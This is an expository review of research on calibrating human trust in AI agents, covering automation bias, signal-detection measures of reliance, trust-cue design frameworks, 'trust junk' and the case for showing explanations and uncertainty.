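# Calibrating human trust in AI agents with trust cues, explanations and stated uncertainty

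## What it means for trust in an agent to be calibrated

Trust calibration is the process by which a person's trust in a machine comes to match what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, where it was developed for autopilots and process controllers before it was applied to artificial intelligence. It now applies to any *cognitive agent*, meaning software or a robot that shares a task with a person and that perceives, reasons, and recommends or acts. A radiologist reading scans with a classifier and a student asking a chatbot homework questions both have to decide repeatedly whether to accept the machine's answer.

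People can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much of the field still uses, describes cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. One remedy is to make the agent show *trust cues*, which are pieces of information that help a person judge how far to rely on it, such as its record on similar cases or its confidence in its current answer. Judging whether trust cues work takes care, because "trust" has several meanings in the research and the measures of it do not always agree.

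### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For an agent that gives answers, trust is a belief about how far one can rely on its outputs for the task at hand. *Reliance* is the observable act of following the agent or handing it the task. *Trustworthiness* is how far the agent deserves trust, which a researcher can determine by checking its outputs against the truth, without asking users anything.

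Trust is only one influence on reliance. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

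A second definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two definitions by proposing that a person decides whether to rely on an agent by weighing how trustworthy it seems against the perceived risk of doing without it. In the paper's example, a driver's outdated navigation system suggests a detour, when staying on the interstate would most likely get the driver to work slightly early. The driver may judge the system quite accurately and still take the detour because they have little confidence in their own sense of the traffic. Calibrated trust therefore does not guarantee a good decision about reliance.

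### Too much trust and too little

*Over-trust* is trusting an agent more than it deserves, and *under-trust* (Lee and See call it "distrust") is trusting it less than it deserves. The corresponding behavioural errors are *misuse*, relying on automation for tasks it can't do well, and *disuse*, rejecting automation for tasks it can do well.

A person's trust can match an agent's capability on average and still be wrong case by case, so Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the agent can do produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the agent (functional specificity) or to a particular moment and situation (temporal specificity). Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and someone gives every answer 80% credence. Their trust is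 well calibrated overall but has no temporal specificity. Rapid trust calibration, in which a person adjusts trust quickly for each case without long experience of the agent, is meant to add that specificity.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them.

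The effect can be very large. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a smaller drop among 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice or ignore it. Their diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when the researchers had planted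 errors in half the cases. Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so neither shows how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a statistical algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who has made the same mistake. Other experiments found people preferring algorithmic judgment to human judgment, a tendency that *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* calls *algorithm appreciation* and discusses alongside algorithm aversion. Neither tendency is universal, so a designer cannot assume which one a given group of users will show.

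### Why studies of trust disagree

Much of the conflict in this literature comes from researchers using "trust" to refer to different measures. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI), compare two studies. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and reported that explanations increased trust, which they measured by counting how often people went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm handled university admissions and reported that the explanation interface left trust, measured by questionnaire, unchanged. The two results are compatible, since an explanation could change what people do without changing what they report about the system.

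Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that trust and reliance diverged within a single experiment. Across 300 trials, eighty people judged whether a grid held more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. Each person answered, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change the answer. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100%, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust ratings, taken every ten trials, stayed flat in both groups. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose slightly in the first group and fell slightly in the second. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

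People's behaviour may have followed the aid's reliability, even though their trust did not, because they were responding to their own doubts. When an aid is nearly always right, a disagreement mostly means that the person has misjudged the squares, and people probably felt least sure on those trials. They would then switch more often with a better aid, even if they had no particular view of it.

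Other studies show a wider gap between people's stated trust in an agent and their reliance on it. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems as prone to invention and weak at mathematics but relied on them heavily, while the pattern was reversed for human experts. The fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation (r = .425) between trust ratings and following the AI across all participants, but a negative correlation within the separate explanation conditions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that some work does find a strong link between attitude and behaviour, so trust ratings can be of some use as a guide to behaviour, but it is not safe to infer one from the other.

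### Measuring trust and reliance

**Self-report** is the most common way to measure trust. The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale is widely used and has a three-item short form. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on both change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicts people's intention to rely on the system. A high score doesn't show that someone's trust is well judged, because it doesn't measure whether the system deserved that trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) add in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that occasional ratings are poorly suited to measuring trust because it changes during use.

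**Agreement** with the AI is the simplest behavioural measure. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the *switch fraction* is the share in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing the advice. Both are easy to collect, but neither accounts for whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction also counts cases where the person would have given the same answer unaided. Nor does behaviour always reveal attitude. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks highly of it.

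**How often people accept right versus wrong advice** is a much closer measure of calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance this way. The older approach counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. A newer one, from Schemmer and colleagues, includes only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. The newer approach requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Holland and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first may change how people regard the advice.

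**Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two kinds of case. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is correct advice. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

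where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The second quantity, c, is response bias: positive when people are reluctant to take advice whatever its quality, negative when they take it readily.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. That makes H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, so d′ is about −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43 and c is about 0.63. By comparison, a person with no bias and a d′ of 1 would accept about 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. People in these datasets were poor at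 telling good advice from bad. They were also stubborn, even though the AI was right in about three out of five disagreements.

The distinction between d′ and c matters for trust cues because a display that only makes an agent look more impressive will lower c, so people will accept more right advice and more wrong advice. To calibrate trust case by case, a cue has to raise d′. The best value of c depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

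### Calibrated models and calibrated people

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" differently, to mean the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right (*model calibration*). Of all the answers to which a model attaches 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated even when the user's trust in it is poorly calibrated. Someone who treats 70% as near certainty over-trusts a well-calibrated model, and so does someone who never looks at the number. Conversely, a user who has learned that a model's "99%" means about 80% in practice may trust a badly calibrated model exactly as much as it deserves.

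A model's confidence can be calibrated without being a useful cue. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users pick out the wrong answers. It would help only if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity.

### A worked example

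Suppose an aid handles 100 cases and marks 60 high-confidence and 40 low-confidence. It is right on 95% of the first group (57 cases) and 57.5% of the second (23 cases), for a total of 80 correct. A person working alone is right 75% of the time in each group.

| Strategy | Right out of 60 high-confidence | Right out of 40 low-confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Always follow the aid | 57 | 23 | 80 |
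| Follow the aid only when its confidence is high | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| The same, but the person is right on only 55% of low-confidence cases | 57 | 22 | 79 |

A person who knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time can do no better than follow it on every case, which gives 80 correct answers. The extra seven correct answers come entirely from the confidence marks on individual cases. If the aid assigned those marks at random, it would be right on 80% of the cases in each group, and the selective strategy would yield 48 + 30 = 78 correct answers, fewer than following the aid every time. A less accurate aid with better marks could lead to a higher combined score than the original. If it were right on all 60 high-confidence cases and only 16 of the other 40, it would score 76 by itself and 90 with the same person. *Beyond Accuracy* derives this effect in general form.

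In the last row of the table, the person follows the same sensible policy, but the team gets one fewer case right than the aid would alone. The team no longer has *complementarity*, the condition in which person and AI err on different cases, so that a team can beat both. For the team to beat the aid, the person must be right on more than 57.5% of the low-confidence cases, which is the aid's own accuracy on them. You can't detect this problem from the person's overall accuracy, because they could still be right on 75 of the 100 cases by getting 53 of the 60 high-confidence ones. Whether the person can do better than the aid on the low-confidence cases depends partly on why its confidence is low. An ambiguous case (aleatoric uncertainty) may be too hard for the person as well, while a person is more likely to be able to help if the model lacks knowledge that they have (epistemic uncertainty).

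People and AI can also combine their different strengths without anyone being asked to calibrate their trust. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in between a fifth and a half of cases. Relative to explained advice, the procedure did worst on the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

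## Design theory: which trust cues an agent can show

*A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for choosing which information an agent should display to help people adjust their trust from case to case. The method is meant for decision-support systems whose algorithms have grown too complicated for operators to verify. It uses a set of visual displays showing the risk and uncertainty of the system's information, so that operators' perception of the system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. The chapter illustrates the proposed design with a worked scenario but does not test it in an experiment.

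Part of the idea appeared earlier, in *Trust in decision aids*, a 1997 report by Marvin Cohen, the chapter's second author, and his colleagues at the firm Cognitive Technologies. The report paired a model of trust with a strategy for training users. Lee and See later drew on this line of work for their notion of resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. The 2014 chapter shifts the effort from training users to designing the display.

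### Five dimensions and five stages

The method centers on a taxonomy that de Visser and colleagues meant to list all the information that can influence a judgment of trust. The taxonomy is a grid of five trust dimensions (intent, performance, process, expressiveness and origin) by five processing stages (perception, comprehension, projection, decision and execution), as listed by Okamura and Yamada (2020) in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. A designer could put a cue in any of the 25 cells.

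Three of the dimensions closely resemble Lee and See's bases of trust in automation: purpose, process and performance. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, illustrate these with an unmanned vehicle. Purpose, which corresponds to *intent*, covers whether people are using the vehicle as its designer intended and what it is doing now, such as looking for threats along a route. *Process* covers whether its algorithm suits the task, for example whether the software only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. *Performance* covers the vehicle's reliability, predictability and capability, such as doing badly on certain terrain but marking threats accurately with a laser pointer.

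The other two dimensions go beyond what the agent does. *Expressiveness* presumably means how an agent communicates, including its voice, wording and any face it has. *Origin* presumably means where the agent and its information come from. People respond to both, so a complete list of influences on trust has to include them, whether or not they are good evidence that an agent is trustworthy.

The table illustrates each dimension with one possible cue for a drone search. These cues do not come from de Visser and colleagues' grid.

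| Dimension | The operator's question | Illustrative cue |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What is this drone trying to do? | A label reading "searching for survivors" |
| Performance | How well does it do that? | Its detection rate over similar terrain |
| Process | How does it reach its results? | A note that it detects people by body heat alone |
| Expressiveness | How does it communicate? | The wording "possibly a person" for a doubtful sighting |
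| Origin | Where do it and its data come from? | The maker's name and the age of its map |

The first three stages share their names with the levels of *situation awareness* in the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model. Perception is noticing the basic elements of a situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is predicting what will happen next. In ordinary usage, decision is choosing an action and execution is carrying it out.

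The stages matter because a fact about an agent that is useful at one stage can be nearly useless at another. A drone's average detection rate helps an operator choose which drone to send. Once the drone has reported a person on a hillside, the operator needs to know how likely that report is to be right.

### One operator and several vehicles

De Visser and colleagues apply their method to a scenario where advanced automation manages missions for multiple unmanned vehicles, and they specify cues for "5 levels of trust evidence". These levels are probably the same as the five dimensions, since *Designing for Calibrated Trust* (Valentine, 2020), a master's thesis on autonomous cars, describes De Visser and colleagues' framework as having processing stages on one axis and trust evidence levels on the other.

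Supervising several drones is a demanding setting for trust. An operator flying one drone can watch its camera continuously, but an operator supervising several has to divide their attention and needs to know which drone most needs checking. That need changes during a mission, and the cues are intended to support operators through every phase.

To see how one row of the grid could unfold, suppose an operator has four drones searching for a lost hiker, and the planning software proposes sending drone 2 over a ridge. Again, the details are illustrative, and all of them belong to the performance dimension:

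- At perception, drone 2's icon fades as its camera signal gets worse.
- At comprehension, a note attributes the fading to fog and gives the drone's detection rate in fog.
- At projection, the map shows how far the drone is likely to get before its battery runs low.
- At decision, the display puts the proposed plan beside an alternative, with the estimated chance of success for each.
- At execution, it compares the drone's actual progress with the forecast, so that the operator can call it back.

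A designer told only to "show how reliable the drone is" might well have produced a single percentage. I think a grid like this is useful in practice mostly because it shows designers what they have left out.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a display of this kind from the US Army's IMPACT project. The interface, used for planning with multiple vehicles, includes maps of each plan, its projected success and its specifications. A later version set two plans side by side and added uncertainty information in a text box. The project's designers took their categories from a different theory, published in the same year as de Visser and colleagues' chapter.

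### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, call their theory the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. They define *transparency* as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model divides this information into three levels, which correspond roughly to parts of the 2014 grid.

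| SAT level | What the operator sees | Nearest part of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Intent and performance, at perception |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it took into account | Process, at comprehension |
| 3 | Predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of the prediction | Performance, at projection |

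The SAT model is narrower than the grid. It has no level for the dimensions of expressiveness and origin or the stages of decision and execution, although Level 1 includes an agent's proposed actions. It also ties each kind of information to one level, whereas the grid pairs every dimension with every stage. A designer working through the grid would come to "process at projection" and might think of warning the operator that a drone will soon switch to a cruder navigation method. The three levels allow that cue but don't prompt a designer to consider it.

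The boundaries between levels have also moved. In their headings, Cha and colleagues put purpose, process, progress and performance at Level 1, and history of performance, potential limitations and likelihood of error at Level 3. This treats an agent's track record as information about the future, which makes sense if the operator looks at it to predict the next result.

Chen and colleagues are more explicit about the workload that transparency adds. Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can predict a situation without first perceiving it, but an operator may not need all three SAT levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome (Levels 1 and 3) may be enough. Each added item gives the operator more to read, so they expect workload to rise with transparency unless the software does some of the work, for example by calculating the chance of success. Filling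 all 25 cells of the grid could therefore add a lot to the operator's workload.

They also do not expect transparency to raise trust. Showing the operator more about an unreliable agent should lower it. They judge a display by whether operators accept accurate suggestions and override inaccurate ones (a higher d′ in signal detection terms). They also list an error that d′ does not capture, in which an operator rightly rejects a bad suggestion but replaces it with another bad one. A trust cue can do little to prevent this error, because the operator has judged the agent correctly but lacks the skill or information to do better.

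### How people find and interpret cues

Both 2014 proposals cover what to display in much more detail than how a person turns a display into a judgment. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, treat the problem as one of communication between a system's creators and its users. They consider whole AI systems rather than models alone because developers and designers choose which trustworthiness cues reach the user. Two products could run the same model, but if one gives only an answer and the other adds a confidence score and a list of known weaknesses, a user might reasonably trust them differently.

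Designers have more and more cues to choose from. Liao and Sundar point to demands for transparency about a model's capabilities, limitations, decision processes and provenance, and to the many explanation techniques from explainable AI. They note that one goal of those techniques is to build trust. A technique can do that without calibrating trust, because it can raise the trust of users who already trust the system too much.

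The most detailed account of the user's side is the trustworthiness assessment model of Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. It adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another. Nobody can see extraversion directly, so an observer infers it from talkativeness or colourful clothes, with varying success. Schlicker and colleagues propose that people judge AI systems in the same way, and that the accuracy of the judgment depends on four things:

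- **Relevance:** how closely the cue is related to the system's actual trustworthiness. Its performance on the task is highly relevant, and the popularity of its brand is much less so.
- **Availability:** whether the user has access to the cue. The quality of the training data may be very informative, but most users have no way to examine it.
- **Detection:** whether the user notices the cue. Time pressure, low contrast or an inconspicuous link can all prevent this.
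- **Utilization:** whether the user interprets the cue correctly and gives it appropriate weight. Lay people seem to give a few personal experiences with a system more weight than the results of large-scale testing, and errors at the start of an interaction count for more than later ones.

A simplified calculation shows why all four matter. Suppose that a user learns about a system through one available cue only, and that the relationships are linear. Write $r_{AC}$ for the correlation between actual trustworthiness and the cue, and $r_{CP}$ for the correlation between the cue and perceived trustworthiness. Then the correlation between actual and perceived trustworthiness is

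$$r_{AP} = r_{AC} \times r_{CP}.$$

Relevance determines $r_{AC}$, while detection and utilization determine $r_{CP}$. In an invented example, a reliability gauge has $r_{AC} = 0.8$ but only $r_{CP} = 0.5$ because users often overlook it, so the product is 0.40. Making the gauge easier to notice could raise $r_{CP}$ to 0.9 and the product to 0.72. A friendly cartoon face that appears on good and bad systems alike has $r_{AC} = 0$, so the product is zero however strongly users respond to it. Users could also rank systems perfectly and still trust all of them too much, an error the correlation does not measure.

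Schlicker and colleagues also argue that a system's "actual" trustworthiness depends on the standards of the person judging it as well as on the system. A novice who wants better results than they would get alone might find 85% accuracy sufficient, while an expert with the same goal might require 95%. The same system can also perform differently for two people with identical standards. For example, a melanoma classifier might be 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient from each group wants at least 90%, only the one with light skin should be satisfied, and a single accuracy figure on the screen would be a poor cue for both.

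Many trust cues are *secondary cues*, which are the results of other people's assessments. For example, a developer tests a system and publishes accuracy figures, a certification body uses those figures to issue a label, and a manager who sees the label recommends the system to staff. Secondary cues save time, but each person in the chain can leave something out or apply standards that the next person does not share. These cues also tend to describe the system as a whole, not the particular answer in front of the user.

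### Trust junk

The main objection to trust cues is that they can raise trust whether or not the agent deserves it. Wall, Matzen and colleagues, in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, call a visualization *trust junk* when designers use it to increase trust even though it has no meaningful connection to the underlying model or data. The name echoes "chart junk", decoration that makes a graph harder to read.

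Wall and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found nine common claims about what fosters trust. Some concern evidence about the system, such as its accuracy, uncertainty and provenance. Others concern the experience of using it, such as the claims that people trust attractive visualizations more and that a virtual character can increase trust in the software behind it. In one experiment they cite, explanations containing no additional information raised trust as much as real ones, so participants were apparently responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

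An honest cue can also mislead. Wall and colleagues report that people are more likely to believe a result when the model gives it a high confidence score, even when the result is wrong. The score comes from the model, so it is not trust junk, but it can harm a particular decision just as much. Showing more detail about uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem, since users may find the detail confusing or trust a familiar format more.

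The paper says that trust junk might sometimes help people work with machines. For instance, it could persuade someone to try a good system they had rejected without considering it. But showing the same reassuring picture beside every answer would lower the response bias, c, without raising d′.

The theories partly address this problem. Chen and colleagues would not count a rise in trust as success. De Visser and colleagues want cues that help an operator diagnose the system's actual trustworthiness, which rules out trust junk as a goal. But their taxonomy still includes it, because the taxonomy covers everything that can influence a trust judgment. For example, a soothing voice fits under expressiveness and a famous logo under origin.

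Schlicker and colleagues' model treats a cue's relevance to actual trustworthiness as a separate condition. They observe that a designer could make any system humanlike regardless of what it can do, so humanlike features may strongly affect perceived trustworthiness while having no relation to actual trustworthiness. This suggests checking whether a bad system could display a proposed cue just as easily as a good one. A face or a slogan fails this check because any system can display one. A record of results on similar cases does better, provided that someone has verified it.

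A trust cue can lose its relevance over time, so checking it once isn't enough. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of virus-detection software that becomes less accurate as viruses mutate. An accuracy figure from before the mutation would look the same on the screen but would be a less reliable guide to the software's current accuracy. A designer can establish whether a cue is relevant for a particular system at a particular time only by comparing it with that system's results.

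### From possible cues to effective ones

A designer can therefore use a taxonomy to see which cues are possible and which kinds a display lacks. Empirical studies are needed to find out which cues work, which to leave out when the operator has little time, and what happens when several appear together. Some later work by de Visser's own group shows why the effect of combining cues matters.

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, led by James Walliser, in which people supervised four simulated drones. The automation on each drone judged images, and participants could inspect an image before deciding whether the automation was right. For some participants all four drones were perfectly accurate, and for others one drone was accurate only 70% of the time. The researchers told some people in each group how the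 drones performed.

People who knew about the faulty drone trusted it much less than the other three, checked its images more often, and made more accurate decisions than people who had the same drones but no information. However, they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than informed people whose drones were all perfect. The researchers call this the *system-wide trust effect*. A grid gives each cue its own cell, but an accurate cue about one drone also changed how people treated the others. Verification rates and response times were best when participants received both transparency feedback and scenario-based training, so training, Cohen's earlier interest, was still useful alongside the display.

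In the same paper, De Visser and colleagues argue that most work either makes machines easier for people to understand or measures people so that machines can adapt to them. They propose teams in which both happen continuously. In their model, person and agent build up *relationship equity*, the running total of helpful and harmful acts between them. Both sides calibrate trust passively by predicting how the other will behave and updating the prediction after the next task. An agent can also calibrate trust actively, for example by lowering expectations when its partner trusts it too much or by trying to repair trust after a mistake. Okamura and Yamada's trust calibration cues, warnings that appear only when a person's behaviour suggests misplaced trust, are a simple example of an agent responding to its user in this way.

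Active calibration would make a display more responsive, but it also makes the trust junk problem more serious. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that either side can use it to hamper calibration as well as to help. An agent that detects doubt could respond with better evidence or with a more reassuring manner, and the user may find it hard to tell which changed their mind.

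## The case for rapid trust calibration

De Visser and colleagues' grid has room for 25 kinds of cue, and the designer must choose among them. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue for two when people have no time to get to know an AI system: an explanation of how it reached each output and an estimate of how uncertain that output is. The paper is a Perspective, an article that argues for a position, and contains no experiment. Its case is based on reasoning about one demanding setting, a military coalition, and on an invented example.

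The paper came out of DAIS, a research programme sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the programme's summary for defence readers, says the techniques "will allow users to quickly obtain a sufficiently accurate mental model". The 2020 paper gives reasons to hope for that but no evidence that it happens.

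### Working with an unfamiliar system

The setting is an operation in which several countries' forces come together quickly and share sensors and AI services. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes how soldiers without technical training might rely on local civilian cameras and number-plate readers in a large city, with AI services from several partners processing the data.

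Tomsett and colleagues list four constraints. The operation may produce plenty of data, but nobody has time to clean and label it for retraining. Conditions change, so the data drift away from the training data. Adversaries may manipulate the data to confuse the models and the people using them. Finally, the network is slow and unreliable, so AI services have to run on low-power devices near the operation. Which services an analyst can reach depends on location, the state of the network and whose task has priority.

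The data problems mean models will often face *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike anything in their training data, so nobody can guarantee how well the models will handle them. The network problem means the analyst may never have used the service before. Civilians can face similar conditions. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, give the example of a known disease breaking out somewhere it has never appeared, where existing models cannot reliably predict its spread.

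### Why experience is not enough

People usually learn where a system fails by using it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019, not the 2025 paper with the same short title), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues describe this as learning the system's *error boundary*, a function that maps each input to whether the model's output is right. The error boundary differs from the model's *decision boundary*, which separates inputs that get different answers.

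Bansal and colleagues studied this learning with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the right answer computed and earn nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players saw the result after every round, and on average they got closer to the best possible score as they went on.

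Players took a while to learn when the AI, Marvin, would fail, though. For one player, Marvin failed only on small circles. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so. More complicated error boundaries led to lower scores, as did objects with more features.

Players did worst when Marvin's errors were noisy on both sides of the boundary. Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain some of this, because accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects, where he was right 85% of the time, earned an average of only one cent. A player who never accepted therefore gave up little.

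An analyst in a coalition operation would find it much harder than these players to learn when the system errs. An image has far more features than a coloured shape, and Tomsett and colleagues expect the error boundaries of image classifiers to be hard to understand. The boundary also moves as conditions change. The analyst may not find out for hours, if ever, whether an identification was right, and even one serious mistake may be unacceptable. Tomsett and colleagues therefore conclude that the system has to communicate its abilities and limits directly for users to calibrate their trust rapidly.

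### Lasswell's model

Tomsett and colleagues treat trust as a communication problem, which lets them borrow a checklist from communication research. Harold Lasswell proposed in 1948 that any study of communication should establish who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect. Richard Braddock later added the circumstances and the purpose. Tomsett and colleagues answer some of these questions and leave others for researchers to answer.

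| Part of the model | In AI-supported decisions |
|---|---|
| Who | The AI system |
| What | Explanations and levels of uncertainty |
| In what form | Open: numbers, words, pictures or something else |
| To whom | The human decision maker, whose knowledge and role vary |
| Under what circumstances | Variable, even within one coalition |
| For what purpose | To improve the person's decisions |
| With what effect | Dependent on what the system communicates, how, when and to whom |

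The model is useful for showing how little we can conclude from a single result, since a display that helps a data scientist at a desk may do nothing for a soldier on patrol, but it makes no predictions. DAIS distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to an AI system, each with its own need for explanation. Its researchers also found that people preferred similar examples as explanations for images, audio and sensor data. For text, people preferred LIME, a method that highlights the words with the most influence on the output. Preference is weak evidence here, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them spot errors.

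### Why ask for both

Tomsett and colleagues want explanations because a model's training objective rarely matches the user's goal. For example, a model might learn to classify enemy vehicles from photographs. An analyst wants to know how dangerous the vehicles are, but the model has learned only what they look like, so it may confuse two that look alike but carry very different weapons. An explanation that highlights the visual features behind an answer could expose this problem. It could also expose flaws in the training data, such as a bias from an earlier operation that nobody noticed before deployment.

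An explanation shows what the model has learned, while Tomsett and colleagues use uncertainty to show what it has not. They focus on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the case.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas show why one probability cannot convey both. They use *subjective logic*, a formalism for reasoning with uncertain probabilities. Suppose there are K possible classes, and that the training data include N examples similar to the new input, of which $n_x$ belong to class x. Then the probability of class x and the uncertainty u are

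$$P(x) = \frac{n_x + 1}{N + K}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{N + K}.$$

Here are three inputs to a classifier with two classes, using invented counts:

| New input | Similar examples of class 1 | Similar examples of class 2 | Probability of class 1 | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class 1 | 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Halfway between the classes | 49 | 49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Unlike any training example | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

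The last two inputs both get a probability of 0.50. The model has plenty of experience relevant to the ambiguous input, but the picture may not contain enough information to decide. It has no experience relevant to the unfamiliar one, so a person who recognizes the object should overrule it. Neural networks do not keep counts like these, so they need a way to estimate them.

### The two vehicles

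In the paper's example, an analyst watches a forward camera whose images go to a vehicle classifier. The classifier identifies a vehicle, and the explanation shows that it focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy doesn't reserve any of its several patterns for one type of vehicle, so he or she infers that the classifier may be mistaken and also learns something about how it works.

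Later, the classifier reports high epistemic uncertainty about another vehicle because the enemy has introduced a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. The analyst does not know this, but the uncertainty is a warning not to trust the classification. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst. The network represents each image as a point in an internal feature space, and an image this unfamiliar lands in a region where position means nothing, so an explanation of the result may be meaningless too.

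Each cue therefore covers a case that the other might miss. But in the first case, the explanation shows only that the classifier had a bad reason, not that its answer was wrong. If the classifier relies on camouflage, explanations will highlight camouflage even when the answer is right. An analyst who responds by doubting every answer becomes more cautious (a higher c) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′). To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the vehicle and recognize it, and the explanation helps mainly by prompting them to look.

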